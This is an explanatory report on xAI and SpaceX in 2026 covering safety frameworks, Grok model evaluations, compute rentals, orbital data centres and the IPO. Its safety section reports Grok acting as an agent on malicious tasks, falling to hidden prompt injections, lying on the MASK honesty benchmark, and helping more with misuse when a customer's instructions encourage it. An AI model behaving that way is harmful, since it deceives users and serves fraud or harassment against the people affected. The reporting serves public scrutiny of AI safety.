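The new framework is firmer in one respect. xAI promised to release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, and the exception for expected benefits is gone. But without published limits, outsiders can't tell what xAI would consider unacceptable. The two-sentence section on governance does not identify who makes the decision.

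### What the law requires

California's SB 53 law has applied to developers of the most advanced AI models since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review). It requires them to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. The law defines such a risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as by helping to create a biological weapon. The sexualized images of real people that Grok makes fall outside that definition, regardless of their number.

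SB 53 works mainly through transparency. It creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but it requires the largest companies to follow their own safety policies. xAI had already released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the safety policy it had published in August 2025, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

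A law of this kind can encourage companies to promise less. If a company publishes a limit of 1 in 20 and its model answers 1 in 15, it has broken its policy, but a breach is much harder to prove when the policy promises only "acceptable" risk. There is no evidence that xAI removed its limits for this reason, but the change made its compliance harder to check.

European rules probably explain much of the new wording. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. xAI took its four risk areas from the code's chapter on safety and security. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and said it might do smaller ones when it updates a model. It released three models in the following three months, so it could keep that promise without fully assessing each one.

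### Did later models meet the commitments?

Grok 4.20 met the honesty limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, a safety report dated 7 April 2026, gives the model's rate of lying on the MASK benchmark as 27 percent. For restricted biology and chemistry, xAI wrote only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests", so nobody outside the company can check whether it met the limit of 1 in 20.

The report also came late. Grok 4.20 was available in February, and Artificial Analysis had tested a beta version by mid-March, according to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new model, but it is unclear whether the beta counted. xAI still did better than in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 without any safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

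Some of the worst results were in areas where xAI had set no limit. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 refused nearly every harmful request, but as an agent it carried out 30 percent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test that includes fraud and harassment. In another test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent was reading, and 33 percent of the attacks succeeded. These weaknesses matter more for an agent that can send emails or issue refunds than for a chatbot. xAI also disclosed that Grok had become more likely to help with misuse when a customer's standing instructions encouraged it, a side effect of following instructions better.

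SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports much better figures. The model refused every dangerous question in the company's biology and chemistry tests. It lied in only 1.9 percent of cases on a modified version of MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying. That change is reasonable, because an actor reading a script isn't lying, but it means we can't compare the figure with Grok 4.20's 27 percent. Grok 4.5 had scored 0.67 percent under the new method, so Grok 4.6 lied more often than its predecessor. The model card has no AgentHarm result, so we don't know whether the earlier weakness remained.

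SpaceXAI wrote and ran a test of hacking requests in which Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of those that were harmful or could be used in an attack, compared with 22.8 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 35.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the company was testing its own model, the results are weak evidence that Grok was safer, but they suggest that the company did at least some safety work.

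The biology results show why refusals matter. Without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 answered 67 percent of questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Grok 4.20 had scored 54 percent, and the human baseline was 22 percent. SpaceXAI concluded that the model was below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge and would give limited practical help to someone already trained. But the June framework gives no numerical threshold for such knowledge, so readers can't check the first claim. The company could test the second by comparing how well people do laboratory tasks with and without Grok.

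SpaceXAI treated AI research mainly as a selling point. It had an early version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up the software that runs Grok. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, and three went into service. Those three made Grok's chat service about 1.5 percent faster at writing answers and 3.1 percent faster at reading requests. The gains are small, but this is the kind of self-improvement that Manuel Kroiss had described in February. The company did not publish a level of ability at which it would add safeguards or slow down.

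### An F from outside reviewers

xAI received an F in July 2026, down from a D the previous winter, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its president is Max Tegmark, whose conversation with Igor Babuschkin had preceded the co-founder's exit from xAI.

The institute's staff used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A. The institute prints both C and C+ as OpenAI's overall grade.

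| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| **xAI** | **0.65** | **F** | **D** | **F** |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

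No company scored above a C+, but xAI had less than half the score of Meta, the next-lowest American company. Reviewers criticized xAI for the sexualized images and for having no data on its models' ability to do AI research. They also found that it had no defined decision-maker or oversight body, which made its limits "effectively non-binding". That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because the December framework made the two limits conditions for release, but the exception for expected benefits supports it.

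The Future of Life Institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The institute relied mostly on public information, so this doesn't prove that no team existed. xAI could have explained who did its safety work in the institute's survey, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. But for the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey. The institute's evidence runs only to 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect the June framework or Grok 4.6.

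### What SpaceX told investors

In its IPO filing, SpaceX estimated Grok's legal costs at more than €460 million, about two weeks of xAI's spending at the rate of early 2026. Those costs alone gave SpaceX little financial reason to slow down a release. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of the rarer disasters that the safety frameworks address, which could be far higher.

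## What happened to the computing power the teams were promised?

In February 2026 xAI offered new recruits about one million H100 equivalents, and it had nearly that much. Within four months it had rented out a large part of that computing power to competitors. Anthropic rented the whole first Colossus data center and some of the second, and Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips. By August, Musk expected only about a tenth of the company's computing power to go to training Grok.

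### Counting to a million

Manuel Kroiss told the February meeting that xAI had a million H100 equivalents, while Musk said it was about to reach that number. According to the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the first phase of Colossus 2 had 330,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. A second building would add 220,000 GB300s, a later version of the same design.

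A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many calculations a second as an H100 at the precision developers normally use for training. The older Colossus 1 contained mostly chips of the H100's generation, so each of those counts as one H100 in the table.

| | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Colossus 2, first phase | 330,000 | 825,000 |
| Colossus 2, second building | 220,000 | 550,000 |
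| **Total when complete** | **770,000** | **About 1.6 million** |

Much of this computing power was still under construction. A member of the Memphis crew said 300,000 of the new chips were ready to use, equivalent to 750,000 H100s. Colossus 1 would bring the total to about 970,000, so Musk's "about to" was accurate and Kroiss had rounded up slightly.

The electricity figures are consistent with Musk's figure of 330,000 Blackwell chips. Each chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. SpaceX reported in its S-1 that its AI computers could draw 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 1 gigawatt at the end of March. Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 gigawatts, which leaves enough for 250,000 to 350,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia also sells Grace Blackwell units that contain two such chips each, but Musk could not have meant 330,000 of those, because they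 would have needed 1.3 gigawatts, more than xAI had.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the computers in Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, the most of any operating AI data center. That would power about 470,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Colossus 2 alone had therefore probably passed a million H100 equivalents by the autumn, but by then xAI no longer had exclusive use of it.

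### Keeping the chips in step

Training one model on a million chips is much harder than owning the chips. In a training run, groups of chips work on different pieces of text at the same time. At the end of each step they combine their results, so every copy of the model changes in the same way. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one bad network link can hold up the entire cluster.

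The engineer who described training Grok 3 on 100,000 chips mentioned failing network switches and "numeric issues" as well as burned-out chips and dropped links. Numerical errors can be worse than a dead chip, because a chip that returns wrong numbers can spoil the combined result before anyone notices.

Stoppages also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Suppose each chip, with its connections, causes one every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Training would then stop every 30 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips and every three minutes on a cluster of a million. If the engineers needed ten minutes to restart from the last saved copy of the model, the smaller cluster would lose a quarter of its time and the larger one would make almost no progress. The software therefore has to keep training without the broken part, and xAI's engineers rewrote theirs to do so.

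Running the chips in step also strains the power supply. Chips draw less power while waiting for each other than while calculating, and they all wait at the same time. If 330,000 chips each cut their power use by a third, demand falls by about 220 megawatts and jumps back seconds later. The Memphis crew said it was using as much power-smoothing technology as it could and would have the world's largest installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries, which can absorb such swings.

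### Renting to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic urgently needed computing power in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, but the company had planned for tenfold growth. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported on 7 May that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, while xAI continued to use Colossus 2. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would also use GB200 chips in Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

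The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays under the contracts in the S-1 covers both sites, though press reports often describe it as the rent for Colossus 1. The contracts run through May 2029, for a total of nearly $45 billion, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)).

Google followed in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 chips and giving SpaceX until 30 September to deliver them, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. The Next Web reported that Google called this bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses.

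Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 chips across the Colossus sites. By that count, Anthropic pays about $3,800 a month per chip and Google about $8,400. Most of the difference probably comes from the age of the chips. If Anthropic has 220,000 older chips and 105,000 Blackwells, and all of Google's are Blackwells, Anthropic pays about $2,600 a month per H100 equivalent and Google about $3,300. The remaining gap may reflect Anthropic's larger order or the growing shortage of chips.

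### Spare capacity or a retreat?

SpaceX told investors that the rental contracts let it earn money from "unused compute capacity", that it had enough left for its own models, and that it could take the chips back if it needed them. Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 at the time. The 90-day notice period supports this account, and so does the choice of Colossus 1, since a company with chips to spare would rent out its older ones first. xAI also trained Grok 4.5, its main model of the summer, on only tens of thousands of GB300s.

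Other observers thought the company was giving up on competing with its own models. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that if Grok were SpaceX's main competitive advantage, Anthropic would be the last company to which SpaceX would rent the servers that train it. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls SpaceX a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips.

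It is surprising that xAI had so many unused chips in May. In February, Guodong Zhang had said that computing power and energy were probably the main limit on the coding work, and Musk had said that all the chips at Colossus 2 would train xAI's models. One likely reason is that xAI had too few researchers left to run experiments on the chips, since more than 50 of the people who worked on Grok's models had left after the merger.

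Spare capacity may explain the first contract, but not SpaceX's later spending and contracts. Its AI business spent $15.8 billion on computing infrastructure in the second quarter and $16.4 billion on capital investment in the third (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). On the August earnings call, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year (SpaceX, transcript, 2026). Google's price comes to about $100,000 a year per chip, so the claim is plausible if a chip costs less than that, including its share of the building, the power plant and the running costs. Such returns would give SpaceX good reason to build data centers for its tenants, and by August it had signed another $6.7 billion of contracts for the six months from October.

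Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion of that, about half. The rentals gave SpaceX a much stronger pitch to IPO investors, but made its AI business depend heavily on a rival that can leave on 90 days' notice.

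The rentals probably began as a way to use idle chips and then became the larger business. SpaceX kept building models and released three more in the summer and autumn. But the chips, which in February were meant to make Grok the best model, had several uses by August, and Grok was one of them.

### What was left for Grok

On the August call, an analyst asked Musk how much of the company's computing power it would have to keep for training Grok. Musk guessed "maybe 10%" and expected the share to fall over time, with far more going to customers and to running models.

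SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June and expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. The table shows an estimate of how SpaceX would divide 2 gigawatts, at 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip. For other contracts, the estimate assumes those customers pay Google's price per chip.

| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Colossus 1 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, Colossus 2 | 0.2 |
| Google | 0.2 |
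| Other contracts from October | 0.3 |
| Left for SpaceX's own use or more customers | 1.0 |
| **Training Grok, at 10 percent of the total** | **0.2** |

Two tenths of a gigawatt would run 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s. That is a quarter of what Kroiss offered recruits, but two and a half times what xAI used for Grok 3. Most of the remaining 0.8 gigawatts would have to go to answering users' questions and running the coding agents that came with Cursor, or to new tenants.

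A smaller share of the computing power could still be a larger amount if the total grew fast enough. Musk expected to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. Ten percent of 8 gigawatts would run about 400,000 Blackwells, equivalent to a million H100s. On those numbers, Grok's developers would get their million H100 equivalents almost two years after the meeting, when rivals would also have far more computing power.

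### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI built its data centers faster than the local grid could supply them, and made up the difference with gas turbines on or near the sites. A turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. It also emits nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks.

In the United States, a company normally needs a permit under the Clean Air Act before it builds a large new source of such pollution. The permit limits emissions and often requires equipment to meet those limits, such as catalysts that can remove about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. Residents can comment before regulators decide. xAI treated many of its turbines as temporary equipment that did not need such a permit.

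The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed. In April 2026 it sued over the turbines that power Colossus 2 from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. In July, Reuters counted 59 turbines without federal permits. Their combined output depends on the models, but at 20 megawatts each they could generate about 1.2 gigawatts, most of what SpaceX's AI computers could draw at the time. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the NAACP's claims.

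At the February meeting, a member of the Memphis team spoke of being "really good partners in the community". The rentals make that harder to argue, because people near the turbines now breathe pollution from generating electricity that partly serves Anthropic's and Google's customers.

Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and would probably reach about 15. One of them had asked how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk replied that Nvidia would send SpaceX a very significant share of its chips, but he did not mention permits.

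### Data centers in orbit

Musk's long-term plan for supplying computing power was to put data centers in orbit. He told staff in February that SpaceX would launch 100 to 200 gigawatts of them every year, and eventually perhaps a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year. The lowest of these figures, 100 gigawatts, is about 70 times the computing power SpaceX had in June.

The best argument for the plan is that solar panels get more sunlight in orbit. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts, and a satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in sunlight nearly all the time. On the ground, a panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 250 watts of sunlight per square meter over a year, after accounting for nights, clouds and low sun. The same panel produces about five times as much power in orbit. Orbital solar power also avoids the need for a large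 battery for the night, a grid connection or turbines near people's homes.

Cooling computers in orbit is hard because space, though cold, is nearly empty. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips, but a satellite can only radiate it. The amount it radiates depends on the fourth power of the radiator's absolute temperature. At 60°C, a good radiator gives off about 630 watts per square meter from each side, so a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers would need about 80 square meters of two-sided radiator, or perhaps 100 after allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Running the radiator at 90°C would increase its output by about 40 percent, but the chips would also run hotter and fail sooner.

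A radiator of that size can be built, but launching it along with everything else is a problem. Musk hopes that Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, will carry over a million tons to orbit a year. For a million tons of satellites to provide 100 gigawatts, each ton has to provide 100 kilowatts. One of Nvidia's current racks, with 72 Blackwell chips, weighs about 1.4 tons and draws about 120 kilowatts, so the computer alone would be too heavy.

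If the solar panels deliver 300 watts and weigh 1 kilogram per square meter, a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 330 kilograms of panels. Radiators weighing 3 kilograms per square meter would add another 300 kilograms. In a 1,000-kilogram satellite, that leaves 370 kilograms for the computer, frame, engines and communication lasers. The computer alone would weigh more than a ton in its present form, so SpaceX would have to strip it down drastically. Musk calls the planned version a "radical simplification" of Nvidia's rack, and much of a rack's weight is metal that a satellite might not need.

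The number of launches is a bigger problem. The next table generously assumes that SpaceX meets the weight target and that each Starship carries 100 tons.

| Starship launches a year | Tons to orbit | Computing power added |
|---|---|---|
| 145, about the number approved or cleared | 14,500 | 1.5 GW |
| 365, one a day | 36,500 | 3.7 GW |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 GW |
| 20,000 | 2 million | 200 GW |

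The figure of 145 comes from *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), which also notes that Starship had reached orbit only twice by 1 December. In August, Musk expected SpaceX to be flying at least once a day within about a year. Even at that rate, launching 100 gigawatts would take 27 years. The lower end of the February plan needs a launch every 53 minutes. SpaceX's Falcon rockets, which already carry most of the world's cargo to orbit, lift about 2,500 tons a year.

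Repairs would also be impractical. A technician in Memphis can replace a burned-out chip the same day, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and radiation there causes extra errors. If 5 percent of a satellite's chips fail permanently each year, it will have lost 23 percent of them after five years. Owners might accept that because chips of that age are out of date anyway, but they would then have to launch replacements for the whole fleet every few years.

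These satellites would also be better suited to answering questions than to training large models. One satellite could hold a whole model, and questions and answers contain little data. Training a large model would require synchronizing thousands of moving satellites over lasers instead of cables. Colossus would therefore still be useful for training even if the orbital plan succeeded.

SpaceX has named its computing satellite Starmind and plans to base it on Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In August, Musk expected the first launches in 2027, a year earlier than the date in the S-1. No Starmind satellite is known to have reached orbit by 6 December.

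The main progress has been legal. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved part of SpaceX's application for up to a million of them and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Each would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). At 100 kilowatts each, the full million would provide 100 gigawatts. Musk's plan would use up the entire license in a year.

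The license is weak evidence that SpaceX can build the fleet, because the first deployment deadline is in 2033 and the FCC did not require a bond that SpaceX would lose if it failed to deploy. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case, but the launch figures also support his view.

SpaceX's spending suggests that it doesn't expect data centers in orbit to replace those on the ground soon. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Six months later, he was planning 15 gigawatts of power plants on Earth for the end of 2027, and he wanted to install the Starmind computer in ordinary data centers too.

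### A factory on the Moon

Musk told staff that to exceed a terawatt a year, SpaceX would have to build the satellites on the Moon and launch them along an electromagnetic track called a mass driver.

Launching a satellite from the Moon is physically easier than launching one from the Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes a speed of about 2.4 kilometers a second, compared with 11.2 for the Earth's. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the Moon requires about a twentieth as much per kilogram, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours. A one-ton satellite would need 800 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a month, plus whatever the launcher wastes. The Moon also has no air to slow the satellite down or burn it up. But the track would have to be about 3 kilometers long even if the satellite could withstand an acceleration of 100 times the Earth's gravity, and about 30 kilometers long if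 it could withstand only ten times. Thin solar panels and radiators would have to survive the launch folded up.

The factory would be much harder to build than the track. Making advanced chips takes extremely pure materials and some of the most complex machines in the world. In August Musk spoke only of making solar panels and radiators on the Moon, which is more realistic. Lunar soil contains silicon and aluminum, and the panels and radiators make up much of a satellite's weight. SpaceX could send the much lighter chips from Earth.

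Musk's numbers for the Moon are inconsistent. He said it would allow 1,000 gigawatts or more a year, but he had just given the same amount, one terawatt, as the limit for launches from Earth. He or the transcription software may have got a unit wrong. He also wanted to capture a millionth of the Sun's energy eventually. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so reaching a millionth of that by adding a terawatt a year would take 380 million years.

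SpaceX has not yet landed a Starship on the Moon. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors in August that the company wants to land astronauts there in 2028, after a cargo landing.

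## How did the reorganization bear on the SpaceX IPO?

There is no direct evidence that Musk reorganized xAI to prepare for the IPO. Commentators connected the two mainly because the reorganization came four months before the IPO. AI was central to the share sale, since SpaceX attributed 93 percent of its potential market to AI. But by June the best support for that claim was the income from renting out chips, and none of the four divisions did that work.

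### What investors knew in February

In February 2026, investors knew that SpaceX planned to go public later in the year, perhaps as early as June, and that half of xAI's founders had left. They had also read press reports that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, had to estimate SpaceX's results because it had not seen the accounts of either SpaceX or xAI. It put SpaceX's 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion and its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) at $7.5 billion. Both estimates were close to what SpaceX later reported for its rocket and Starlink businesses, which together had revenue of $15.5 billion and EBITDA of $7.8 billion. xAI's results remained a large unknown.

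Figures for the combined company came out only in April, when two people familiar with the accounts described a 2025 loss of nearly $5 billion, according to GMT8 Press' *SpaceX incurred a loss of nearly $5 billion dollars last year* (2026). Outsiders could therefore see xAI's staffing problem in February, but not the size of its financial problem.

### Was the reorganization meant for investors?

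The Reuters story that DZRH News carried said Musk was overhauling xAI's management "ahead of a planned initial public offering", but it did not say the IPO was the reason. The only reason Musk gave in the story was that xAI had reached a certain size. Nolan worried that the departures could complicate the listing and scare off investors.

The reorganization was plausibly connected to the IPO. A company about to sell shares wants to show who is in charge of what, especially after losing half its founders. Musk's silence about such a motive is weak evidence against it, because American securities law restricts how companies can promote their shares before an offering.

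The timing is weak evidence that the reorganization was linked to the IPO. Musk had planned the IPO since December, so anything xAI did that winter came before it. He also had to reassign Tony Wu's and Jimmy Ba's work whether or not SpaceX went public. A message from Musk or advice from a bank linking the new structure to the share sale would be better evidence, but none is known.

The prospectus is partial evidence that Musk did not design the four divisions for investors. If he had, SpaceX would probably have used them to explain its AI business. The summary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) instead has three headings: computing infrastructure, the Grok model, and applications for consumers and businesses. SpaceX also warned that the AI business was still "being integrated" and that its strategy was "still developing". But by then the divisions were over three months old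 and three of the four had lost their original leaders, so SpaceX may have dropped a structure that no longer looked good.

### The AI segment's accounts

SpaceX filed its S-1 on 20 May and amended it on 1 June. SpaceX's AI segment combines xAI with X, and the accounts include both companies for all of 2025.

| | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.20 billion | $0.82 billion |
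| Operating loss | $6.36 billion | $2.47 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | –$1.24 billion | –$0.61 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.73 billion | $7.72 billion |

SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $6,355 million in 2025, not the $3.2 billion that some secondary sources give. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services made an operating profit of $4,423 million that year, and the space segment lost $657 million. The company as a whole lost $2,589 million, which is consistent only with the larger AI loss. If the AI segment had lost $3.2 billion, SpaceX would have made an operating profit. The $3.2 billion figure is probably the segment's revenue, $3,201 million, reported as a loss by mistake.

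The operating loss is much larger than the EBITDA loss mainly because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment losing its value. Depreciation is a real and very large expense for a company that buys AI chips by the hundred thousand.

Most of the segment's revenue probably came from X. Sacra estimated X's annual revenue at more than $3.3 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the whole segment's revenue for the year. That estimate may be a little high, or may reflect a year-end rate above the 2025 average, but it suggests that Grok brought in little of the total.

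The reorganization had no visible effect on these figures by the end of March. Revenue was only about 2 percent above the 2025 average, and the segment lost $3 for every dollar of revenue, up from $2. Its EBITDA loss plus capital spending, a rough measure of the cash it used, rose from $1.2 billion a month in 2025 to $2.8 billion a month in early 2026. Seven weeks is too short to judge a new structure, but the growing losses and spending show why xAI needed SpaceX's money.

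SpaceX needed money too. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter, and it had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted a little over five months.

Investors could also check Musk's February figure of about 600 million monthly users for X. SpaceX reported 520 million monthly users across X and Grok in December and 550 million in March, and warned that its count of accounts could include bots. About 117 million of the March users, or 21 percent, used Grok's AI features.

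### A $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX told investors that it had identified the largest "total addressable market" in human history, at $28.5 trillion excluding China and Russia. The term means the revenue a company would have if every possible customer bought from it.

| Market | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
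| Consumer AI subscriptions | $0.76 trillion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $0.60 trillion | 2% |
| **All AI** | **$26.5 trillion** | **93%** |
| Starlink internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Space | $0.37 trillion | 1% |

SpaceX's market estimate equals about 30 percent of the yearly output of the world economy outside China and Russia. That output is about $95 trillion, compared with roughly $115 trillion for the whole world. The comparison is rough because revenue counts some goods several times on their way to the final buyer. But a market that size makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work that businesses now pay people to do.

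The claim therefore depended heavily on work of the kind assigned to two of the four divisions, coding and Macrohard, although xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard in March. SpaceX could also sell businesses ordinary access to Grok, but that would be a much smaller change than replacing their office work.

An addressable market is also a poor guide to revenue. The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about 1/8,000 of the market SpaceX claimed for AI. If the true market were only a tenth as large, the segment would still have had room to grow a hundredfold. Whether customers would choose Grok over its rivals mattered more, and that can't be inferred from the size of the market. SpaceX warned that its market estimates might be inaccurate.

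### The sale of 12 June

Companies usually propose a price range before an IPO and narrow it after meeting investors. SpaceX instead announced a single price of $135 a share in its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 3 June, and kept to it. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 12 June.

The number of shares comes from SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, also had an option to sell 15 percent more at the same price.

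| | Shares | Raised at $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sale | 555,555,555 | $75.0 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 83,333,333 | $11.25 billion |
| **Total** | **638,888,888** | **$86.25 billion** |

Some reports give $86 billion rather than $75 billion because they include the option, which the banks evidently used in full.

The price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable, or about 95 times its 2025 revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that about 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue that year. The departures that had worried Nolan in February did not prevent the sale, even though the other five co-founders besides Musk had also left by then.

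SpaceX sold only about 5 percent of its shares, which makes the early price a weak measure of what the company was worth. Nasdaq had changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, expected index funds to add $30 billion to $50 billion of demand. At the IPO price, that would buy between a third and nearly three-fifths of the shares SpaceX sold.

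### The share price up to December

| Date (2026) | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135 | IPO price |
| 12 June | $161 | Close on the first day |
| 16 June | Above $200 | SpaceX decides to buy Cursor |
| 23 June | $151.60 | Early trading, after a three-day fall |
| 16 July | $131.11 | First close below the IPO price |
| 6 August | About $107 | Large block sold as some early investors become free to sell |
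| 28 October | $145.23 | Eight days after the third-quarter results |
| 27 November | $127.44 | |
| 4 December | About $132 | |

The June fall erased more than $600 billion of market value in three trading days, according to The Standard's *SpaceX extends losses after US600 billion wipeout tech stocks slide again* (2026). Other technology shares were falling too. The July close comes from Redmond's *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*, which also reports a further drop of more than 5 percent the next day, after SpaceX aborted a Starship launch attempt.

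On 4 August SpaceX published its first results as a public company. Its shares fell 11 percent, The Next Web reported, although revenue had beaten expectations. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the drop to capital spending of $18.4 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected.

Many investors feared 6 August, when the first lock-up ended. A lock-up is an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell for a set time after an IPO. About 7 million shares changed hands at the opening bell, at a price agreed overnight, but the stock then rose 6 percent (Roytburg, 2026, *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*). Fortune (2026) expected a much larger release after the third-quarter results, of roughly 900 million shares, more than SpaceX had sold in the IPO. That may have contributed to the stock's fall in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX Class A Shares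 Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*). Musk's own shares stay locked up until 2027.

The last price is calculated from the percentage gain in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). At $132, people who bought in the IPO had lost about 2 percent, those who bought at the end of the first day had lost 18 percent, and those who paid $200 had lost a third.

### What the rental contracts were worth

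Supporters of the IPO price relied heavily on the contracts to rent chips to Anthropic and Google. At full rates, the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, eight times the AI segment's revenue in 2025.

Because of the 90-day notice period, SpaceX could count on only about three months of rent at any time, but that $6.5 billion was still twice the segment's 2025 revenue.

How much the cancellation clause matters depends on why a customer leaves. If Anthropic left because it had built its own data centers while chips were still scarce, SpaceX could probably rent the same chips to someone else. If demand for AI fell across the industry, several customers might leave at once, and SpaceX would have to accept much lower rents while still owing the money it had borrowed to build the data centers.

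### Critics and supporters

Several analysts thought SpaceX was worth much less than its IPO price implied. The table divides their estimates by about 13.1 billion shares, the number implied by a $1.77 trillion valuation at $135 a share. The results are approximate, partly because analysts treat cash and debt differently.

| | Value of SpaceX | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, main estimate | $780 billion | $60 |
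| Aswath Damodaran | $1.3 trillion | $99 |
| **IPO price** | **$1.77 trillion** | **$135** |
| Morningstar, most optimistic case | $1.97 trillion | $150 |

Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuing companies, modeled rockets, Starlink and xAI separately. He did not find it plausible that xAI, with its huge losses, would win a significant share of a $26 trillion market. He also expected mood and momentum to drive the share price.

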